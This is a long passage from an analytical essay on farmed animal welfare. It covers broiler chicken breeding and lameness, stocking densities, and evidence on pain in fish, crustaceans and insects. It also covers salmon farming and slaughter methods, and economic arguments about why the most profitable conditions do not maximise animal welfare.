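The method since then has been much the same, with better statistics. Breeders measure a flock, let only the best birds reproduce, and repeat. Chickens suit this well because they mature quickly and have many young. A hen can produce about 120 chicks a year and a cockerel nearly 1,000, while a cow may have one calf, so chicken breeders can be very selective. Zuidhof's team estimated that weight at 42 days rose by 3.3% a year, which compounds to more than a fourfold increase over 48 years.

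Only a handful of companies do this work today. BuzzFeed News' *Chicken Companies Are Trying To Breed A Bird That Suffers Less* names Cobb, Aviagen and Hubbard. They select among pedigree flocks, whose descendants become the great-grandparents, grandparents and parents of the birds that farmers fatten. If every breeding hen had 120 chicks, half of them female, one pedigree hen would have about 26 million broiler descendants four generations later. Real numbers are lower because not every bird breeds, but one company's choice of what to select for still affects an enormous number of animals.

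### Lameness

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) is the most thorough survey of how broilers walk. It covered 176 British flocks belonging to five companies that together produced over half the country's chicken. About three days before slaughter, trained vets watched at least 250 birds in each flock and scored their gait from 0 to 5. According to *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Broilers*, a bird that scores 2 has a definite defect that does not hinder it, a 3 has obvious trouble moving, a 4 takes only a couple of steps before sitting down, and a 5 cannot walk.

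Of about 51,000 birds with an average age of 40 days, 27.6% scored 3 or worse for lameness, including 3.3% that scored 4 or 5. The true figures were probably higher, because only willing companies took part and farmers had already killed many of the lamest birds.

The vets also recorded about 150 facts about how each farmer kept the flock. Birds walked better if they had more hours of darkness, whole wheat in their diet, or feed pellets that had crumbled to dust. All three slow growth, because chickens stop eating in the dark, digest whole wheat slowly, and eat less when the pellets are poor. Older birds and birds in more crowded sheds walked worse. A flock made up entirely of the better of the two main commercial breeds scored 0.24 points lower than a flock of the other. To get the same improvement from space alone, a farmer would have had to remove 18.5 kg of chicken from every square metre,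 more than half of the average stock.

Because this was a survey rather than an experiment, some of these associations may have other causes. But at the first visit, 8.5% of one company's birds scored 3 or worse, compared with 22.7% to 29.7% at the other four companies. Farmers can evidently reduce lameness a good deal without giving up commercial breeds.

Broilers' clumsy walk may be painful, and not just the mechanical result of a wide breast on short legs. The best-known evidence comes from Danbury and colleagues, who in 2000 offered lame and sound broilers a choice between two feeds, one containing the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamest ate the most, which suggests that their legs hurt. Knowles and colleagues chose a gait score of 3 as their cut-off because other painkiller studies suggested that birds at that level can be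 in pain. McKenna recounts that in the 1990s the animal scientist John Webster estimated that about a quarter of heavy broilers were in chronic pain for about a third of their lives.

### Hearts, muscles and skin

Breeders enlarged the broiler's muscles faster than the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that the heart may pump harder to meet the demand, sending more blood to the lungs than their vessels can take. Pressure then builds up, the right side of the heart strains and may fail, and fluid leaks into the belly. Farmers call this condition ascites, or water belly. It is worst at high altitude, and when researchers compared two strains, the one that gained more weight also lost more birds to it. Most fast-growing birds never develop it, though, and *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*,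 a 2026 review, cautions that the evidence does not prove that rapid growth inevitably causes heart failure.

After hatching, the breast muscle grows mostly by thickening its existing fibres, and the small blood vessels between them do not always keep pace. Many birds develop "wooden breast", in which the muscle turns hard, or "white striping", in which fat and scar tissue run through it. Researchers have studied these conditions a lot because they spoil the meat, but it is less clear how much they trouble the living bird.

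Skin damage depends on the condition of the litter and how much the bird sits. Droppings make the litter wet and give off ammonia, and a bird that sits in it gets sores on its feet and burns on its hocks, the joints that rest on the ground. Heavy, lame birds sit the most. According to B.T.'s *Bred skare af partier vil forbyde turbokyllinger* (2026), a Danish news report, most Ross 308 chickens, which live for about 33 days, spend their last couple of weeks sitting down.

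### The hungry parents

Farmers slaughter broilers before the worst effects of their growth have time to develop. The broilers' parents carry almost the same genes but have to live long enough to breed. The parent flocks in Zuidhof's experiment were 46 weeks old. Farmers ration the parents' feed because the birds would grow too heavy to stay healthy and fertile if they ate as much as they wanted.

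*Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, a 2024 review, reports that hungry breeders fight more, peck and sometimes cannibalise one another, and show hormonal signs of stress that increase with the severity of rationing. The faster a breed grows, the less its parents are allowed to eat relative to their appetite. Modern breeders also have about half the body fat they had 30 years ago, according to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*. The same review notes that growth and reproduction are negatively correlated, so selecting for one tends to reduce the other.

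Besides going hungry, breeding birds in the EU commonly have their beaks, toes, claws or combs trimmed by farmers, according to EFSA's *PLS*, a plain-language summary of its 2023 opinion on broilers. Breeding companies may keep the older generations of the breeding pyramid in bare individual cages.

There are far fewer parents than broilers, but each parent is hungry for much longer than a broiler lives. At 120 chicks per hen per year, about 600 million mothers would be enough to produce the 76 billion broilers that people kill annually.

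Breeders changed the broiler itself, so better housing can't fully remove the harm. Caged hens and crated sows, by contrast, are fairly normal animals that an indifferent farmer put in a bad place, and someone else could later let them out. A considerate farmer who buys Ross 308 chicks can give them daylight, straw and a field, but they will still grow faster than their legs and hearts can easily bear. If the farmer rations their feed, they go hungry. The only full remedy is to breed a different chicken, and a few companies decide whether to do that.

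The contest rewarded weight and meat, and so did its successors. Breeders had reason to select against traits that killed birds before slaughter, but much less reason to worry about a bird that limped for its last ten days and still reached full weight.

### Litter, ammonia and space

Stocking density for broilers is the weight of birds per square metre, so chicks start with plenty of room and lose it as they grow. *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare*, a 2020 study, gives the legal limits and the limit campaigners ask for. The last two columns below show what each figure means for 2.2 kg birds.

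| Limit | kg per m² | Birds per m² | Floor per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU maximum | 42 | 19 | 520 cm² |
| UK maximum | 39 | 18 | 560 cm² |
| Better Chicken Commitment | 30 | 14 | 730 cm² |
| EFSA's recommendation | 11 | 5 | 2,000 cm² |

At the EU's maximum stocking density, a full-grown broiler has less floor space than the area of a sheet of A4 paper. Many farmers send 20 to 30% of the flock to slaughter about a week early, which gives the remaining birds room to keep growing.

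Crowding harms the birds partly by worsening the air and litter. More birds produce more heat, moisture and ammonia, so a farmer with good ventilation can offset some of the effect. In a large trial published in 2004 by Dawkins and colleagues, commercial producers stocked their sheds at a range of densities. Differences between producers in the conditions inside the sheds, such as temperature, humidity and litter, affected the birds more than density did. The gap between the best and worst companies in the gait survey also suggests that how producers manage their sheds matters.

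But the trial covered only densities that producers might plausibly use, so it doesn't show how birds would fare with several times as much room. EFSA's experts tried to answer that by pooling their own structured estimates and by modelling the floor space a chicken takes up when it rests, walks, stretches and forages. The results fell between 10 and 12 kg per square metre. *Welfare of broilers on farm* concludes, with 66 to 100% certainty, that a limit of 11 kg would prevent skin damage and let the birds move, forage and keep themselves comfortable, provided the rest of the shed met its standards.

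EFSA also recommended that broilers grow by no more than 50 grams a day. A bird at that limit would take about 43 days to reach 2.2 kg, compared with 34 or 35 now. The other recommendations include raised platforms, a covered veranda, ammonia below 15 parts per million, and dry litter with fresh material after the second week. European farming organisations called the density limit the "most shocking" proposal. They calculated that it would reduce the number of birds in each barn by 72%, according to FeedNavigator's *EU farming organizations aghast at EFSA broiler and hen welfare recommendations* (2023).

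### Slower breeds

The Better Chicken Commitment, known in Europe as the European Chicken Commitment, is much less demanding of farmers than EFSA's recommendations. Companies that sign it promise to buy slower-growing breeds kept at no more than 30 kg per square metre, with natural light and things to perch on and peck at.

Slower-growing birds generally do better in trials. The 2020 study, which compared breeds and densities under commercial conditions, found them healthier and more likely to behave in ways that suggest enjoyment. They are also livelier. A manager at the American producer Perdue told BuzzFeed News that the birds escaped from their pens during research and the company had to redesign the chicken house.

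However, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study from 2026, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. It examined only birds that had died or that farmers had put down, though, and most lame broilers survive to slaughter. A slower-growing breed could have far fewer lame birds overall even if leg trouble accounted for the same share of its deaths.

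Slower-growing birds also live longer, so any mild discomfort lasts longer too. A chicken that takes 56 days instead of 34 to reach 2.2 kg lives about two-thirds longer, and producing the same amount of meat means keeping about two-thirds more birds at any time. If broilers' lives are bad on the whole, the switch reduces total suffering only if the average day becomes at least 40% less bad. The Welfare Footprint Institute has modelled a breed that reaches about 2.5 kg at 56 days and expects the change to prevent pain overall. That seems plausible, because the severe problems, such as lameness and heart failure, are the ones most dependent on growth. A partial defence of fast growth is that it lets people eat the same amount of chicken while killing fewer birds, since one Ross 308 at 56 days weighs more than four chickens of the 1957 strain.

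### Cost and emissions

A slower-growing chicken eats more to reach the same weight because it uses energy to stay alive for more days. According to *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, a bird that reaches 2.2 kg at 56 days needs 27% more feed energy than a current fast-growing one. More feed requires more farmland and causes more greenhouse gas emissions. The US National Chicken Council was already using this argument against slower-growing breeds in 2017 (Fortune, 2017).

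Two studies have quantified the effects of the European commitment. The consultancy ADAS did one for AVEC, the trade association of Europe's poultry processors. The other, Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system*, uses 2024 as its base year and was intended to give a view independent of the industry, according to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*.

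| Change per kg of meat | ADAS | Wageningen |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | +38% | +19% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | +24% | +11% |
| Land use | – | +14% |

Wageningen's cost figure is an average for six countries, and its environmental figures are for the Netherlands. About a third of the extra cost on Dutch farms comes from feed, and most of the rest from housing and labour, because each shed holds fewer birds. Poultry World's *Poultry welfare comes at a cost* puts the cost of new sheds across the EU at more than €8 billion. It also reports interim results from a Belgian trial in which slower-growing birds produced more than twice as much ammonia.

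The campaign group Compassion in World Farming replied that ADAS had left out breeding and processing, where slower-growing birds do better. In AgNavigator's *Debate heats up over economic and environmental impacts* (2024), the group's representative said these birds have more productive parents, fewer rejected carcasses and lower mortality. Wageningen University & Research found that slower-growing Dutch flocks also received fewer than 2 daily doses of antibiotics per bird per year, compared with 10 to 12 in conventional flocks.

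The emissions objection is correct, but the effect is modest on Wageningen's figures. If people ate a tenth less chicken because of the higher price, total emissions would stay about the same.

### How breeders answer

Breeders say they no longer select for growth alone. Wageningen University & Research's *Researchers from WUR-ABG contribute to new book on future perspectives* (2026) describes a new chapter on the history of broiler breeding that emphasises a shift in goals toward health and welfare. Leg health is a reasonable target for selection because it is partly heritable, and the gap between the two main breeds in the British survey shows that lameness varies among fast-growing chickens. *Effects of strain and stocking density on leg health* cites the similar view that breeders could ease the conflict between welfare and productivity by better using the genetic variation in existing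 strains.

Breeders may also be near the limit of how fast a chicken can grow. The researchers who estimated the extra feed for slower birds calculated that even a chicken at its apparent biological limit would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's, so companies have less to lose by giving priority to other traits. But breeding for stronger legs would not end the parent birds' hunger. As long as the breed keeps its present appetite and growth rate, farmers have to restrict the parents' feed, and EFSA warns that further selection for fast growth will make their hunger worse.

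### Pledges and bans in 2026

By mid-2024, about 380 companies had signed the Better Chicken Commitment in Europe, according to AgTechNavigator's *Study shows rise in feed and water needs with Better Chicken Commitment* (2024). Results differ greatly between countries, as Connor Jackson, who runs the campaign group Anima, describes in Restaurant Online's *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026). Dutch supermarkets have stopped selling fast-growing chicken, every German supermarket has promised to do so by 2030, and Norway's chicken industry says it will abandon fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027. In Britain, about nine in ten chickens are still fast-growing, although the supermarket Waitrose completed its switch in 2025 and many food-service companies had set a 2026 deadline.

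American campaigners began their push about a decade ago. McKenna explains that one obstacle is the industry's dependence on uniformity. Companies plan feed deliveries, fuel orders and slaughter machinery around birds that all reach the same size at the same age.

Denmark may become the first country to ban fast-growing breeds. In October 2026 the broadcaster TV 2 showed hidden-camera footage from a shed in North Jutland where the chickens got three hours of darkness a day instead of the required six, so that they would eat more. On the British survey's figures, losing three hours of darkness would worsen a flock's walking about as much as switching from the better commercial breed to the worse. The minister for animal welfare, Christian Rabjerg Madsen, then said he would work for a national ban (B.T., *Minister vil arbejde for forbud mod turbokyllinger i Danmark*, 2026). The government also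 wants the EU to ban these breeds (Bryant, *Denmark pushes for an EU ban on ‘turbo chickens’*, 2026).

Danish farms produce about 70 million of these chickens a year, and nine parties have pledged to work toward a ban. Parliament voted down a similar proposal in 2024, partly because the government at the time preferred to wait for the EU. That proposal would have banned the production, sale and import of the Ross 308. A ban on production alone would still let Danish shops sell the same breed from farms abroad.

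## Farmed fish, shrimps and insects

Fish, shrimps and insects each outnumber broiler chickens on farms. Few scientists doubt that broilers can feel pain, but scientists are less sure that fish, shrimps and insects feel anything. Many of these animals are also worth much less to their owners than a broiler, which is worth a few dollars. A young shrimp or a mealworm is worth a fraction of a cent.

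### Pain in fish

According to *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022), nobody disputes that bony fishes have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damage. Researchers disagree about whether signals from these cells lead to an unpleasant feeling or only to a reaction.

The best-known experiments began in 2003, when Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected the lips of rainbow trout with acetic acid, bee venom or salt water, and handled a fourth group without injecting it. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (Elwood, 2021) reviews the results. All the fish breathed faster and stopped feeding, but the acid and venom groups took longer to recover. Those two groups also rocked from side to side on the gravel, and the acid group rubbed their lips against the gravel and the side of the tank. Morphine greatly reduced the rocking and rubbing, and in a later study a local anaesthetic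 did too.

Elwood defines a reflex as a short-term reaction that does not depend on the animal's other needs. Trout seem to do more than react by reflex. They normally avoid unfamiliar objects, but trout with acid in their lips did not, as if the pain distracted them. Morphine restored their caution. Fish also weigh the risk of an electric shock against getting food or staying near a companion. The results are mixed, since Atlantic cod injected with acetic acid did not rub the spot.

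Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, argues that feeling requires certain neural structures that mammals and birds have but fish lack. On this view, a trout's reactions come from a limited set of reflexes. Elwood replies that very different brains can perform the same function. For example, octopuses and crabs can see, though their brains are unlike a human's.

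The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that fish react only by reflex. They are weaker evidence against the view that fish weigh one need against another but feel nothing while doing so, because no behavioural test can rule that out for any animal. Most specialists seem undecided. Key restated the argument in a 2016 article that drew 43 published responses, 83% of which took no firm position on whether fish feel pain.

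### Octopuses, crabs and shrimps

The British government commissioned the London School of Economics to review the evidence of sentience in cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies. The team chose eight criteria for sentience and rated how confident it was that each kind of animal met them. The table gives the ratings for four kinds. Penaeid shrimps include the main farmed species.

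| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Lobsters and crayfish | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nociceptors | Very high | High | High | High |
| Has brain regions that integrate information | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Nociceptors connect to those regions | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Painkillers or anaesthetics change its responses | High | Very high | Very high | Medium |
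| Trades off threats against rewards | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Protects itself flexibly when hurt or threatened | Very high | Very high | Low | Low |
| Learns in more than the simplest ways | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
| Values painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Birch and colleagues call the evidence of sentience "very strong" when they have high or very high confidence that an animal meets seven criteria, "strong" for five and "substantial" for three. The evidence is very strong for octopuses, strong for true crabs, and substantial for lobsters and crayfish. For penaeid shrimps, they have high confidence on only one criterion, but they note that scientists have barely studied these shrimps. A low confidence rating means that the evidence is thin or poor, not that the animal probably fails the criterion. The team was never confident that an animal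 failed a criterion.

Some evidence on whether shrimps feel pain comes from their relatives. In Elwood's laboratory, researchers brushed acid onto one antenna of glass prawns. The prawns groomed that antenna much more than the other, but less if researchers had first numbed it with a local anaesthetic. Hermit crabs leave their shells to escape electric shocks, but it takes a higher voltage to drive them out of a preferred kind of shell, and they are less likely to leave if the water smells of a predator. But another group found no such grooming when it used hydrochloric acid on three species of prawn, and morphine seems to make shore crabs limp and unresponsive in general rather than relieve pain.

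Birch and colleagues recommended that British law protect all cephalopods and decapods, including little-studied species. They pointed out that the law already covers every vertebrate, though scientists have studied only a few species, such as rats, in depth. Parliament then extended the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 to both groups, as members of the review team recount in *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*.

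### Insects

For a long time, the standard argument that insects feel no pain was that they do not behave as if injured. *Organic Edible Insects* describes the classic example, published in 1984, of a locust that kept feeding while a praying mantis ate it.

*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews more recent evidence to the contrary. In one experiment, bumblebees learned that a blue target held sugar water and a green one did not. The researchers then showed them a turquoise target, a colour between the two. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to it faster than the others, much as a person in a good mood might expect the best. Bees that had experienced a simulated predator attack were more hesitant. In other experiments, bumblebees repeatedly rolled small balls for no reward, and crickets that kept losing fights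 fell into a lasting depression-like state. Drugs acting on serotonin made this state less likely.

Behaviour that looks like suffering can be misleading. Animals that cannot escape repeated shocks may stop trying even once escape becomes possible. This looks like despair, but researchers have produced the same effect in decapitated cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues conclude that some subjective experience in insects is increasingly probable but not certain. *Honeybee Sentience*, another review from 2025, interprets a bee's prolonged grooming of a wound as a protective reflex rather than proof that the bee feels pain.

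Farmed insects are an even harder case because most of this evidence comes from adult bees, flies and crickets, while farms mainly raise and kill the larvae of black soldier flies and mealworm beetles. Fruit fly larvae can learn to avoid a smell they associate with something unpleasant, but Chittka and colleagues don't think this kind of learning is enough to show consciousness.

### Farmed salmon and sea lice

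Salmon are the most valuable of these animals and the best documented. They hatch and grow in freshwater tanks, then move to net pens in the sea. The official annual review, *Norwegian Fish Health Report 2025* (Moldal, Wiik-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), reports that 54.8 million salmon died in Norwegian sea pens in 2025. Another 43.3 million died in the freshwater stage, not counting fish of 3 grams or less.

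| Year | Risk that a salmon at sea died within the year |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 16.7% |
| 2024 | 15.4% |
| 2025 | 14.2% |

The risk of death in 2025 ranged from 9.4% in the far north to 20.1% in the worst region. By comparison, 3 to 5% of indoor laying hens die by 60 weeks of age. The improvement seems to be continuing. Fish Farming Expert's *Norway reports another six months with a decline in fish mortality* gives 5.8% for the first half of 2026, down from 7.3% a year earlier. The government's target is about 5% for a full year.

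Sea lice, small parasites that graze on a salmon's skin, cause much of the damage. They thrive where hosts are plentiful, so the density of salmon matters along a whole stretch of coast as well as within each pen. Lice treatments fell in one northern region in 2025, and Moldal and colleagues think a smaller stock of salmon probably helped. High density within a pen also helps other parasites establish themselves and slows wound healing.

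Lice have evolved resistance to the medicines that once controlled them, so farmers now mostly remove them from salmon with hot water, fresh water, or machines that wash or brush the fish. Each treatment involves crowding and handling the salmon, which can damage their skin and gills. Stress also weakens their immune systems, so infections often follow. Fish that already have gill disease struggle to get enough oxygen during the treatment. The water temperatures that work best against lice are also the worst for the fish. When researchers put rainbow trout in water at 26 to 34°C for 30 seconds, the trout showed clear signs of stress and reacted most strongly at 32°C and above. Norway's food safety authority announced a ban on hot-water treatment but did not carry it out.

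In 2025 farmers reported more weeks of drug-free delousing than ever. This kind of delousing accounted for 653 of the 1,488 serious welfare incidents that fish farms at sea reported to the authorities. Nearly half of all sites share data on causes of death. At those sites, injuries caused a third of salmon deaths and infections caused 28%.

Farmers also stock the pens with "cleaner fish", such as wrasse and lumpfish, which eat lice off the salmon. Farmers added about 19 million in 2025 and recorded 12.7 million deaths. Cleaner fish are a clear case of instrumental preservation, because they are kept only to remove parasites from another farmed animal. Many die of starvation, disease, or the mechanical delousing they were meant to replace.

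Norwegian regulation also gives farmers who want to expand a reason to delouse often. Whether farms in a region may grow depends on how many young wild salmon die from lice, not on how the farmed salmon fare. Under one exemption from the growth limits, a salmon may go through as many as six drug-free treatments, though Moldal and colleagues know of no public evidence on how fish cope with that many. A vet or fish health biologist has to prescribe every treatment, but in a 2025 survey, one in three of them feared losing work if they disagreed with a farmer about whether a treatment was necessary.

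Some farms have switched to submerged or partly closed pens that keep salmon away from the surface water where young lice gather. Fish health workers who have worked with these pens generally report fewer lice treatments, but the pens cost more and are harder to run.

### Death in air, on ice and by stunning

Producers kill the vast majority of the world's farmed fish without stunning them, according to *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* (Lambert, Gräns and colleagues, 2026). The methods that Mood and colleagues list for the most numerous species include leaving tilapia in air or in a slurry of ice and water, cutting the gills of catfish, gutting fish alive, and putting pond loach in a bath of salt. Customers take many carp home alive and kill them there.

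A short time out of water can seriously harm fish. In one experiment, researchers exercised rainbow trout to exhaustion and then held some of them in air. After twelve hours, 88% of the trout that had stayed in the water were alive, compared with 62% of those held in air for 30 seconds and 28% of those held for 60 seconds.

In 2025 researchers used the Welfare Footprint Institute's method to estimate the pain of trout that die in air. Global Seafood Alliance's *Study measures fish suffering during slaughter* reports an average estimate of 10 minutes of intense pain per fish, with a range of 2 to 22 minutes depending on factors such as fish size and water temperature. The average is about 24 minutes per kilogram. Electrical stunning, if it works properly, could prevent 60 to 1,200 minutes of moderate to extreme pain per dollar of capital cost. At those rates, sparing one trout its 10 minutes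 would cost about 1 to 17 cents. Like the estimates for hens, this one relies partly on judgement, and it also assumes that trout feel pain.

*Rainbow trout welfare*, a comparison of stunning methods, describes immersion in ice water as one of the most widely used techniques for trout, but also as stressful and slow. A blow to the head or an electric current can make a fish unconscious quickly, but both are easy to get wrong. On German farms, 92.2% of trout showed no sign of consciousness after a blow and 83.3% after an electric shock, according to *Is humane slaughtering of rainbow trout achieved in conventional production chains*. The figure for electric shock may be too high, because a weak current can paralyse a fish that is still conscious.

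Norway requires producers to stun fish before killing them. EU law requires only that fish be spared avoidable pain and has no rules for stunning them. Even with perfect stunning, fish would be crowded, pumped and transported beforehand, which may cause more distress in total than the killing itself.

### Shrimp farms

Female shrimps kept for breeding often mature slowly in captivity. Many hatcheries respond by cutting off an eyestalk, which contains glands whose hormones inhibit egg development. Birch and colleagues describe this practice, eyestalk ablation, as common worldwide and recommend against it.

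The offspring grow up in ponds, where leftover feed and droppings rot, using up oxygen and releasing ammonia. A farmer can add aerators or change the water, but crowded shrimps are still vulnerable to outbreaks of disease that can kill many of the shrimps in a pond. Nobody monitors shrimps individually, and the farmer may not know how many have died until the harvest.

Welfare campaigners have made some progress on slaughter. According to Global Seafood Alliance, the producer Sea Farms has installed an electrical stunning system in Thailand, and the British supermarket Co-op says that by 2027 it will buy only shrimps that have been stunned and come from suppliers that do not practise eyestalk ablation. It is less certain how well stunning works on animals this small. An electric current can induce a seizure-like state in larger decapods, and it reduces but does not eliminate the nervous system's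 response to boiling water. Birch and colleagues judged electrical stunning "better than nothing" and called for more research, especially on small species.

### Insect farms

Insect farmers have fewer rules to follow. The EU's general directive on farm animals leaves out invertebrates, so EU law does not require producers to look after insects' welfare. *Identification of Legal Barriers to the Rearing and Processing of Insects* adds that the conditions that give the best survival and output are "most probably" also good for the insects. The Brambell committee rejected a similar argument about farm animals, though the argument is somewhat more plausible for fly larvae, which naturally crowd together in rotting food.

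Common ways to kill farmed insects include freezing, scalding and shredding. Shredding is probably the quickest if the blades are sharp and the larvae small. *Organic Edible Insects* notes that researchers had studied how the method of slaughter affects the product, but none had specifically looked for a fast and potentially painless method. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a 2026 review, argues that severe disruption of an insect's body could matter morally even without evidence of pain.

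Insect farming has so far struggled to make money. The largest failure is Ÿnsect, a French company that raised mealworms for animal feed, pet food and fertiliser. AgFunderNews' *Judicial liquidation for Ÿnsect as insect farming sector ‘struggles to become competitive’* reports that it laid off staff in 2023 while moving from feed toward the more valuable pet food market, then became insolvent and sought court protection in 2024. According to AgTechNavigator's *Ÿnsect’s collapse raises big questions* (2025), the company had raised more than €600 million, but its highly automated plant was too expensive to scale up. It went into liquidation on 1 December 2025, according to Géorisques' *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2026), a French government inspection report. A smaller site was to continue under a new venture that makes fertiliser from insect by-products.

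The insect companies that survive will have little to spend on welfare, because insect meal has to compete with cheap feeds such as soya and fishmeal.

### When a death costs less than care

A farmer who cares only about profit will pay to prevent deaths when:

cost of care per animal < reduction in the risk of death × value of the animal when it would have died

Care that lowers an animal's risk of death by ten percentage points is worth more to a farmer when the animal is expensive to replace. Moldal and colleagues put the cost of young salmon at 8.40 Norwegian kroner per kilogram of fish produced, or about 42 kroner (roughly $4) for a 5 kg salmon. Even if the fish would have died on its first day at sea, the care is worth about 40 cents per salmon. If a young shrimp cost 0.4 cents, the same care would be worth 0.04 cents per shrimp. A $100 vet's visit that achieved this improvement would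 pay for itself with 250 salmon, but would need 250,000 shrimps. The shrimp farmer may do better to skip the vet and stock extra shrimps to replace those that die.

A farmed animal gains value as it grows. If a shrimp sells for 10 cents at full size, preventing its death just before harvest is worth 25 times as much as preventing it at the start. Farmers therefore have the least financial reason to prevent deaths among the young. The Norwegian review leaves the smallest salmon out of its mortality figures because some losses at that stage are expected. If digital minds ever exist and are cheap to copy, they might be as easy to replace as young farmed animals.

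Shrimps and most fish also produce huge numbers of young in the wild, and nearly all of them die early, so a farm pond may well be safer than the sea. But farmers decide how many young to hatch, and because replacements are cheap, they can profit from hatching animals that will probably die.

Many farmed salmon die even though they are valuable to farmers. Moldal and colleagues estimate that mortality, slow growth, wasted feed and other biological losses cost Norwegian farms 15.28 kroner per kilogram, more than a fifth of the total cost of production. This preliminary figure uses an impossible baseline in which every fish is perfectly healthy, but it suggests that farmers would gain a great deal from healthier fish. Sometimes one farm pays for a measure that mostly benefits others. If pancreas disease reaches a new region, killing the infected stock within a month saves the region an estimated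 521 million kroner, but the infected farm may do better financially by waiting until its fish are bigger.

The calculation also leaves out any suffering that neither kills an animal nor reduces the farmer's income from it. A trout that suffocates for ten minutes at slaughter can still be sold, so stunning it first prevents no loss unless it improves the meat or the buyer insists on it. Norway's government has proposed a levy linked to mortality, which would give farmers a financial reason to keep more salmon alive, but not to spare the survivors painful treatments. In 2025, parliament backed the general direction of the reforms but postponed the most far-reaching measures for further study.

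## Why the most profitable conditions are not the best for the animal

Farmers often answer critics by saying that they could not make money from animals they treated badly, a reply that was already common when Ruth Harrison attacked factory farming in 1964. The agricultural economists Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, quote a more recent version, "Profitable animals are happy animals." This is partly true, since a starving or sick hen lays few eggs. But Lusk and Norwood show that a farmer maximizing profit will still crowd a hen, even if they assume for the sake of argument that her welfare and egg production rise and fall almost exactly together. Lusk and Widmar (2019), in *Economics and Markets for Animal Welfare*, call the farmers' claim the "Animal Welfare Fallacy".

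### McInerney's curve

Economists usually discuss the problem with a graph by the British agricultural economist John McInerney, which plots an animal's welfare against its productivity. In *Animal welfare ethics economics and productivity* (McInerney, 2002), the curve starts at point A, where the animal lives wild and nobody tries to raise its output. When people feed it, shelter it, treat its diseases and keep predators away, its output and welfare both rise, until welfare peaks at point B. Farmers can raise output further by confining the animal, controlling its diet and breeding it for yield, but each gain past B lowers its welfare. At point C the animal is under so much stress that it can't survive, and production collapses.

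In 2002 McInerney noted that many people thought some farms were already close to C. The examples were heart failure in broilers, and lameness, infertility and udder infections in high-yielding dairy cows.

The curve gets steeper as it approaches C because of diminishing returns. Each extra egg or litre of milk reduces the animal's welfare by more than the last one did. If that is right, the first steps back from the most intensive methods should improve welfare a lot and reduce output only a little.

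McInerney presents the curve as a way of thinking and did not derive it from data. Harvey and Hubbard (2013), in *Reconsidering the political economy of farm animal welfare*, explain that nobody can yet plot real farms on it because researchers have not agreed on a single measure of welfare. The vertical axis shows welfare as people perceive it, and they may be wrong about what an animal feels.

### Who chooses the point on the curve

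In McInerney's account, governments set a legal minimum by banning what they regard as cruelty, and above that minimum the level of welfare depends mostly on what people buy. Shoppers who don't know or care about welfare, or who are too poor to act on their concern, push farms down to the minimum. A few rich and strongly principled buyers would pay for point B, and most people would choose something in between. In practice, supermarkets often choose for them by setting standards that suppliers must meet.

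The animals have no say in how they are kept. McInerney argues in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (2016) that people have no reason to pay for a change that benefits only the animals. This is close to the attitude of an indifferent optimizer, except that McInerney expects many people to feel better when animals are better off, which gives the animals' welfare some indirect weight.

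Competition affects the choice in two ways, which Harvey and Hubbard help to separate. Some farms are so badly run that they lie inside the curve, and their owners could improve both welfare and output with existing methods. Competition pushes these farms toward the curve, which is often good for the animals. Once a farm is on the curve, though, better welfare generally means less output. If buyers pay nothing extra for welfare, farmers who give up output for it earn less than their rivals, and over time welfare across the industry falls toward the legal minimum. McInerney, who writes of intensive farming that "nobody planned it this way," calls welfare a "free good" in this situation because farmers pay nothing for using up more of it.

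### Eggs per hen and cost per egg

McInerney's curve is less helpful for understanding crowding, because it is drawn for a typical animal and crowding usually reduces what each animal produces. A farmer may still want crowding, because a fuller cage of hens spreads the cost of buildings, cages, heating and labour over more eggs.

Suppose a farmer puts n hens in a cage. Each hen costs c per year, mostly for feed and for the young hen herself, and lays y(n) eggs, a number that falls as the cage fills up. The cage costs F per year however many hens are in it. Then:

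cost per egg = (F + cn) / (n × y(n))

In the invented example below, a hen costs $18 a year.

| Hens in the cage | Eggs per hen | Eggs per cage | Cost per egg if F = $0 | If F = $20 | If F = $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 280 | 1,120 | **6.43¢** | 8.21¢ | 10.00¢ |
| 5 | 270 | 1,350 | 6.67¢ | **8.15¢** | 9.63¢ |
| 6 | 260 | 1,560 | 6.92¢ | 8.21¢ | **9.49¢** |
| 7 | 240 | 1,680 | 7.50¢ | 8.69¢ | 9.88¢ |

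If a cage is free, eggs are cheapest with four hens in it, the number at which each hen lays best. With the same hens, eggs are cheapest with five to a cage if the cage costs $20, and with six if it costs $40.

Another hen is worth adding as long as the extra eggs cost less than the current average per egg. The fifth hen adds 230 eggs to the cage's total for $18, or 7.8 cents each. The sixth adds 210 at 8.6 cents each, and the seventh adds only 120, at 15 cents each. With five hens in a cage that costs $40 a year, the average egg costs 9.6 cents, so a sixth hen lowers the average, but a seventh would raise it unless the cage cost more than $126 a year.

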